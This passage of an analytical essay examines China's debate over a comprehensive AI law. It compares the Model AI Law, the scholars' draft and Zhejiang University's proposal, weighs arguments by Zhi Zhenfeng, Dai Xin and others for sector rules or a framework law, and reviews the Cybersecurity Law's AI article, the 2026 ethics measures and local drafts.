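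| Liability | A developer or provider that breached its duties pays unless it proves it was not at fault | Breach of duty for ordinary AI; presumed fault for critical AI; users liable for their own fault |
| Support for industry | Eight articles in version 1.0; tax credits and special zones added in 2.0 | Eighteen articles, including computing power for small companies, tax credits and insurance |

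Wang and colleagues call the Model AI Law centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft flexible and tiered. They are right about timing, the largest difference between the two. The Model AI Law bars a listed project until the state approves it, while the scholars' draft lets the project go ahead, subject to supervision afterwards.

The Model AI Law is more centralised than the scholars' draft, but the difference is smaller in practice because its new office would still share authority over AI with other agencies. The scholars' draft leaves each agency in charge of its own industry and adds a mechanism to coordinate them. But it does not name a body to lead that mechanism or provide a way to settle disputes, so the overlapping authority that worried the Model AI Law's drafters could continue.

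Both texts are tiered, with strict control for one group of systems and lighter duties for another, and both leave regulators to set most of the boundary between the groups. Article 61 of the scholars' draft provides for a finer system of grades, but regulators would have to write it.

The case for calling only the Model AI Law precautionary is even weaker. The scholars' draft explicitly places large foundation models in its top rank, and has the stricter liability rule for critical AI and a higher maximum fine (5% of the previous year's turnover, against 4%). Wang and colleagues write that the scholars' draft imposes compliance duties only after designation, but only the extra duties for critical AI depend on designation. The pre-release assessment and the labels apply to everyone. Article 49 also makes companies obtain any permit that another law or a State Council regulation requires,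 so the government could add permits later without amending the law.

The Model AI Law has also changed. Zhou and colleagues describe the licensing in version 3.0 as "risk-calibrated". A company choosing between the drafts would care most about whether it needed approval before training and whether it could train on copyrighted works. The scholars' draft is more favorable to companies on both points.

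### The Zhejiang University proposal

A third academic draft appeared around 1 October 2026, after officials had begun to promise "comprehensive" legislation. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) names four issuing bodies: Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School, its institutes for digital law and for legislation, and the Zhejiang Legislation Research Institute. The draft has eight chapters and 99 articles. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reports that the team cut it from 174 articles over nearly six months. Team members visited leading internet firms and more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou, and exchanged views with ministries.

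The proposal rests on a theory that its main spokesman, the law professor Sun Xiaoxia, set out in *中國人工智能立法* (2026). The Chinese word for the "intelligence" in AI, 智能, combines 智 (roughly, judgement) and 能 (the ability to get things done). Sun argues that many systems have far more ability than judgement, and that the danger comes from giving them tasks (事) that need both. A highly autonomous model that cannot explain its outputs may do little harm in a game but could do serious harm in a court or a clinic.

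The Zhejiang proposal separately grades a system's ability to act, its "cognitive maturity" and the task it performs. Ability to act has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously. Cognitive maturity, which covers accuracy, explainability and the ability to catch errors, also has four. Tasks have three levels, based on how serious and reversible the harm could be and how many people it could affect. Each assessment applies to a particular version, use and setting, and must be repeated when the system or the task changes.

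Sun's own example is medical imaging. AI can analyse scans very quickly, but its reasoning is limited on difficult cases, so hospitals should assign it work by difficulty. Sun would move a weak system to simpler tasks instead of scrapping it. By this reasoning, the hospital supplier's model might be good enough to summarise routine records but not to diagnose rare diseases. The two earlier drafts, by contrast, would tend to classify the product as a whole.

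As part of this theory, Sun rejects risk lists as the starting point for a law. Sun also opposes copying the European Union's AI Act, which Sun considers based too much on where people use AI and too little on what a system can do. This criticism is not quite fair, since the act has separate duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable.

The Zhejiang proposal also has something close to a risk list. It presumes that a task is high-impact if it concerns health, liberty, dignity, equal opportunity, major property, education, jobs, social security, the courts, law enforcement or public safety, or could significantly affect many people. It bans some uses whatever their impact. Its main addition is an assessment of whether a given system is good enough for a given task.

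That is a sensible question, but it would be hard to answer in law. The three scales produce 48 combinations, and regulators would have to decide which are acceptable. Sun told Red Star News that the team still needed to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how assessments would fit with existing liability rules. Sun's essay proposes inferring judgement from observable abilities such as reasoning, explanation and self-correction. But this measures judgement by performance, when the theory is meant to separate the two.

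Scholars interviewed by Caixin thought the proposal responded to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. Having to repeat an assessment for each new version and use could bring back some of that burden.

According to Caixin, the proposal also addresses training on illustrators' work without permission. At the same time, the team did research for a Hangzhou regulation to promote the AI industry. The city's draft would "moderately" widen fair use for training data while protecting owners' rights, as Huang (2026) reported in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见*. A city cannot create an exception to national copyright law, so companies in Hangzhou could rely on wider fair use only if a national provision like the scholars' Article 24 allowed it.

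## The arguments for and against a single law

Even scholars who want China to wait before passing an AI Law accept that some AI rules need more authority than a ministry can give them. They disagree with the law's supporters about whether a single statute should provide that authority, and how soon.

Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the two earlier academic drafts, argued for a comprehensive law in May 2024 in the essays by Yang and colleagues. The journal's editors wrote at the time that speeding up AI legislation had become the mainstream view among scholars. Several NPC deputies proposed a law in 2025, and Legal Daily put the story on its front page that June, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). In September 2026, Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, called for faster work on a "Basic Law on Artificial Intelligence", according to ScienceNet's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*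 (2026).

Others support passing a law once certain conditions are met. They include Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same CASS law institute as Zhou Hui, and the legislative official Wang Hongyu. He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body, suggested in March 2026 that local governments could legislate first and the country could then learn from them (Global Times' Chinese edition, 2026).

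Defenders of sector-by-sector rules as a permanent alternative are harder to find. Geopolitechs came close in July 2024, calling Wang's phased approach "the correct path" and predicting that safety standards would guide companies far more than "principles and vague laws". In March 2026 Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPC Standing Committee, told Global Times that the rank and form of AI legislation still needed study, which leaves open whether China will pass a single law.

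### The case for a law soon

Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, told Global Times in March 2026 that China's AI rules were fragmented and mostly addressed one specific problem at a time. Li said the country lacked a higher-ranking law to set common principles and divide up powers. Zhou Hui had made much the same complaint about the rules' rank in 2024.

But legislators can raise the rank of a rule without writing an AI Law. They could put a training-data exception into the Copyright Law and a presumption of fault into the Civil Code, and the State Council could turn the filing rules into an administrative regulation. So the low rank of existing rules is a good argument for new legislation on AI, but only a partial one for a single statute.

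Overlap between agencies is harder to fix with piecemeal rules. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) lists nine national bodies with a role in regulating AI. Cheng Ying, the engineer on the team that wrote the scholars' draft, reported in 2024 that companies struggled to tell how evaluations of large models differed from ethics reviews, and wanted the law to create a single assessment system. Wang Yi, from the same CASS institute, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that scattered rules without a common purpose leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice, and proposes a dedicated AI law designed to build public trust.

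Narrower rules can remove some duplication. For example, the ethics measures of April 2026 waived a second expert review for systems that already undergo ethics checks under other AI rules. A single law would not necessarily remove more duplication, since both 2024 drafts could leave agencies with overlapping powers.

Cheng said Chinese developers relied mostly on foreign open-source datasets, partly because copyright kept them from using commercial collections and academic databases. Cheng wanted the AI Law to define fair use for training. By contrast, a deputy head of the China Writers Association called in March 2025 for faster work on standards to protect copyright from AI, according to *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025).

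The lawyer Zeng Lin told Procuratorate Daily in October 2026 that changes to the Copyright Law, judicial interpretations and guiding cases would have to settle the question. None of these requires an AI Law. Wang Hongyu had also suggested handling fair use in training through interpretation. That would be quicker than a new statute, but courts would have to work within the exceptions copyright law already allows.

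Supporters also disagree about what a liability chapter should contain, and a law passed now would have to choose between their views. Cheng argued that existing rules put too much responsibility on companies that offer AI services, which often have little control over the underlying model, and proposed an exemption for open-source models and a "safe harbour" for providers that delete illegal content once notified. Pan Jingui, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Procuratorate Daily that such safe harbours do not transfer easily to generative AI, because developers shape its output by choosing the data, designing the model and filtering the results.

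Chinese courts are already settling some AI copyright questions case by case. In a dispute over the character Ultraman, a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform can share liability for copyright infringement if it profits from the infringement and fails to take reasonable precautions. The Beijing Internet Court has recognised copyright in an AI-generated image where the user had enough creative control, while courts in Suzhou and Shanghai refused protection where they found too little human input. Legal 500 interprets these rulings as applying one test, the extent of the human contribution. If so, companies already have some standard to follow, though a law could make outcomes easier to predict.

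Supporters expect a law to give companies more certainty. But Cheng, who supported a law, advised legislators to keep it "coarse rather than detailed" (宜粗不宜细) and leave subjects such as self-driving cars to other laws. Zheng Zhifeng, another contributor to the essays, expected legislators to do this. Companies would then know little more than they do now until implementing rules were issued.

Several scholars see a law as a source of influence abroad. Zhang Linghan wrote in 2024 that countries compete in the "soft power" of their legal systems as well as in technology, and Cheng thought China had limited time to help shape international rules. But China has been active internationally without such a law, launching its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and later ratifying the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization. A law might give other countries a text to copy,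 but its supporters offer little evidence that those countries would copy it.

### Zhi Zhenfeng's case for sector rules first

Zhi gave the fullest argument for waiting in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview Legal Daily published on 3 July. Zhi said China should keep to its practice of making urgent rules first and passing laws as subjects mature. Under Zhi's proposal, it would regulate AI field by field for now and adopt a unified AI law when the time is right.

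Zhi's first reason is that China's short, targeted rules have already dealt with real problems, including the misuse of facial recognition. The second is that industries use AI so differently that a law trying to cover them all could end up stating only empty principles, while a law for one sector can be more precise. Zhi also expects court cases, local laws and legislative experiments to supply material for a better national statute later.

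Whether China is ready for that statute depends, in Zhi's view, on how well legislators understand:

- AI itself, and in particular the patterns behind its development;
- its uses in industry, without which they cannot decide what to regulate or how strictly;
- the AI rules China already has and how regulators apply them.

These conditions are sensible but open-ended, because Zhi does not explain how to tell whether China has met them or who would decide. The last is the easiest to meet, because China has been enforcing AI rules since 2022. The first may never be met if the technology keeps changing quickly. In the 2024 essays, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University argued instead that AI's risks had become fairly stable and fell into recognisable types, even as stronger models appeared. That judgement looks weaker now, because by 2026 Chinese regulators were writing rules for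 companion chatbots and for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

Zhi also argued that over the next three to five years, legislators should first make it easier to use and trade data, algorithms and computing power, and clarify when companies may train on data. Zhi considers this the area with the fewest rules and the greatest constraint on the industry. Legislators should then strengthen the systems for algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment, and "in due course" move them from departmental rules to higher-ranking legislation. The remaining priorities are to divide liability among developers, providers and users, and to connect Chinese legislation with international governance.

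This agenda covers much of what supporters want from an AI Law, so Zhi disagrees with them more about the form and timing of legislation than about its content. The work would last until about 2029 to 2031, but Zhi does not say that the unified law must wait for it to finish.

### Speed, competition and the record so far

The pace of change in AI is a reason to delay a law, but delay also carries risks. Experts who spoke to Procuratorate Daily in October 2026 raised the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily steer a technology early on, but they cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time they understand the harms, the technology has spread and is hard to change. In 2024, Zhang Linghan had proposed addressing this problem with a law that lets regulators revise its risk grades as technology develops. The details would still be in low-ranking documents, but a statute would back them and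 could authorise heavier penalties.

Wang Hongyu put more weight on international competition. In a July 2024 speech summarised by Geopolitechs, Wang warned against exaggerating the risks of early AI and said that too much concern for safety could lose China its competitive position. Wang cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles with a red flag. Critics blame the act for holding back the British car industry. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (April 2026) described a later article by Wang on the subject as adding new priorities while keeping to the earlier thinking.

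The Red Flag Act is an odd example to cite against a comprehensive law, because it was a narrow rule about one kind of machine. Sector rules can be just as restrictive. Caixin reported complaints about duplicate compliance in October 2026, when China had no AI Law.

Zhang Linghan used the same slogan as Wang, that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, to support a law with exemptions and reduced duties. Cheng argued that because China is still catching up with the United States, a law should regulate a few powerful or risky systems closely and relax the rules for the rest. Opponents of strict regulation can still support a statute. Sun Xiaoxia argued in June 2026 that calls for early, strict and all-round regulation treat very different systems alike and let "risk anxiety" drive policy, but four months later Sun presented the Zhejiang proposal for a comprehensive law.

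Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, gave a more favourable account of China's existing method in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (March 2026). Under "trigger-based regulation", the state lets a technology develop and steps in quickly when concrete risks appear, often postponing broad legislation until problems are severe and politically prominent. Zhang thought this tolerance had been central to the early growth of China's internet industry. Its main drawback, she acknowledged, is that sudden policy changes can frighten investors, as they did during the earlier crackdown on technology companies. A law passed in calmer conditions might reduce that risk.

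Evidence on how well the narrower rules work is mixed. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Procuratorate Daily cited a university team's finding that, after that, users were almost 40% more inclined to question content of unknown origin. In one cross-border case of AI-generated fake news, tracing those responsible took 12 hours, compared with a previous average of 72. A single case is weak evidence, and the newspaper noted that many videos, posts and livestreams still carry no label. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a national campaign against unlabelled content, services that had not made the required filings, and poor control of training data. Departmental rules can evidently support enforcement, but compliance was poor enough to need a campaign.

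### Dai Xin's framework law

In the same Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University Law School, was as positive as Zhi about China's record. Dai said regulators had built up reusable tools while governing social media, online games and e-commerce, but wanted AI legislation to concentrate on a top-level framework with two layers. An "issue framework" would guide or require everyone in the industry to attend to key social values and rights. A "governance framework" would state who decides each kind of question and by what procedure.

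Dai wanted companies to have room to experiment within safety limits, and clear ways to comply at the level of data, models and applications. Dai also wanted social protections to keep the public's trust, and thought a complete and workable framework would improve China's credibility abroad. Dai did not say when the law should pass.

Such a law could avoid some of the emptiness that worries Zhi, because a clause can state precisely which agency is responsible for a decision even if nobody yet knows what the agency should decide. The issue framework is more likely to end up as a list of good intentions. Dai's governance framework would also address the overlap between agencies more directly than either of the 2024 drafts. It might be the hardest part to pass, because the ministries whose powers it divided would have a say in the bill.

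Zheng Zhifeng had proposed something similar in 2024. Zheng argued that an AI law should write down what people already agree on and refer the rest, such as property rights in data, to other laws, because even the Civil Code, which rests on long experience, leaves many questions open. In October 2026 Procuratorate Daily reported an early consensus among scholars that China should not expect to pass a single comprehensive law in one step. A short framework law would be consistent with that consensus.

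### The EU AI Act as model and warning

Chinese scholars on several sides of the argument cite the AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024. In *人工智能立法*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) treat it as a model to adapt. They find Chinese AI legislation unclear about its goals and regulators, incomplete in structure and coverage, and too rigid in method. They recommend general provisions followed by specific ones, with requirements that vary with a system's use. They also want explicit safety limits so that an overly broad idea of security does not harm innovation.

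Wang Yi reports the criticism that the act's strict grading makes it harder for small companies to enter the market. In 2024, Cheng used the act as an example of restraint, because most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems and it gives small companies easier access to supervised testing and lower assessment fees. Both descriptions can be true, since the act requires little of a small company with a low-risk product, but one making a medical device could find compliance costly.

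The EU's act mainly covers systems that a company puts on the market or into service. Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law wanted a Chinese law to go further and cover AI from development to use, with an exception for pure research. Wang Hongyu advised against blindly following other countries. The European example is therefore more useful for designing a law than for deciding whether to pass one.

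### What China has done instead

Instead of passing a comprehensive law, the legislature has so far added a single article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. While the amendment was under review, Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, said that it responded to the new challenges AI creates online (Cao, 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*). The article's first paragraph, as translated in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026), commits the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision.

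This partly fills the gap in rank, because ministries can now point to a national law that mentions AI supervision. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor whose article Cowhig translated, welcomed the provision for writing experience from scattered rules into statute. But as Legal 500 notes, it creates no detailed compliance duties. Its first paragraph also doesn't name a regulator or address liability or copyright. The provision is a small example of the unobjectionable but hard-to-apply general clauses that Zhi fears from a comprehensive law.

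The ethics measures, which the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued on 3 April 2026, are much more concrete. They cover AI research and development that may raise ethical risks, including work not offered to the public, which the 2023 generative AI measures exempt. Organisations must set up an ethics committee, or use an outside review centre if they cannot. Reviewers check matters such as fairness, human control, explainability and privacy, and normally have 30 days to decide. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the full text of the measures.

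Government-organised experts must then review three kinds of project a second time: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can influence public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. The hospital supplier's model would probably need this second review if it made diagnoses with little human involvement, but perhaps not if it only summarised records for doctors.

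The result is close to the Model AI Law's permits, and Geopolitechs calls it a "quasi-administrative approval process", though formally the organisation's own committee or review centre makes the final decision, based on the experts' opinion. The measures still contain no penalties of their own. Violations are punished under laws such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and it is unclear what punishment would follow if none of those laws prohibits the conduct. Responsibility remains divided, with the science ministry coordinating ethics supervision in general, the industry ministry leading on AI and other departments supervising their own fields. A patient harmed by an approved system would gain no new right to compensation.

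China is using a sector statute to regulate self-driving cars. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that went to the Standing Committee in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Cities had already run pilot schemes, and Angela Huyue Zhang counted robotaxis in more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, compared with six in the United States. If the chapter passes, it will give driverless cars a national legal basis, which local pilots could not. Xinhua's summary mentions no rule on who pays after a crash, which is where a sector law could improve most on general principles. Even a complete chapter would not cover AI in hospitals or banks, which would each need their own rules.

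Local governments have made the most progress on general AI legislation. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. Outlook's *瞭望丨AI立法地方探路* (2026) reported in October that Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had drafts in first reading. Guangzhou's draft was about to have its third reading, and Hangzhou and Guangdong province had published theirs for comment.

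These drafts would fill some gaps in national rules. Jiangsu's would make providers explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as healthcare, finance and justice to people whose rights those decisions may affect. Hangzhou's would have officials guard against companies using AI as a pretext for dismissing workers. It would also require records of decisions public bodies make with AI, so that others can review them. Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited trials of technologies whose risks are still uncertain.

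Zhang Linghan told Outlook that the local laws were a trial for national legislation, as Zhi and He Jie also hope they will be. Differing local rules make compliance harder for companies that operate nationally, since a hospital supplier might have to give patients an explanation in Jiangsu but not in the next province. Local legislators also cannot change the basic rules of civil liability or copyright. The experts and local officials who spoke to Outlook wanted national law to settle who is responsible when AI causes harm, who holds rights in training data and AI output, and how to govern services that cross provincial borders.
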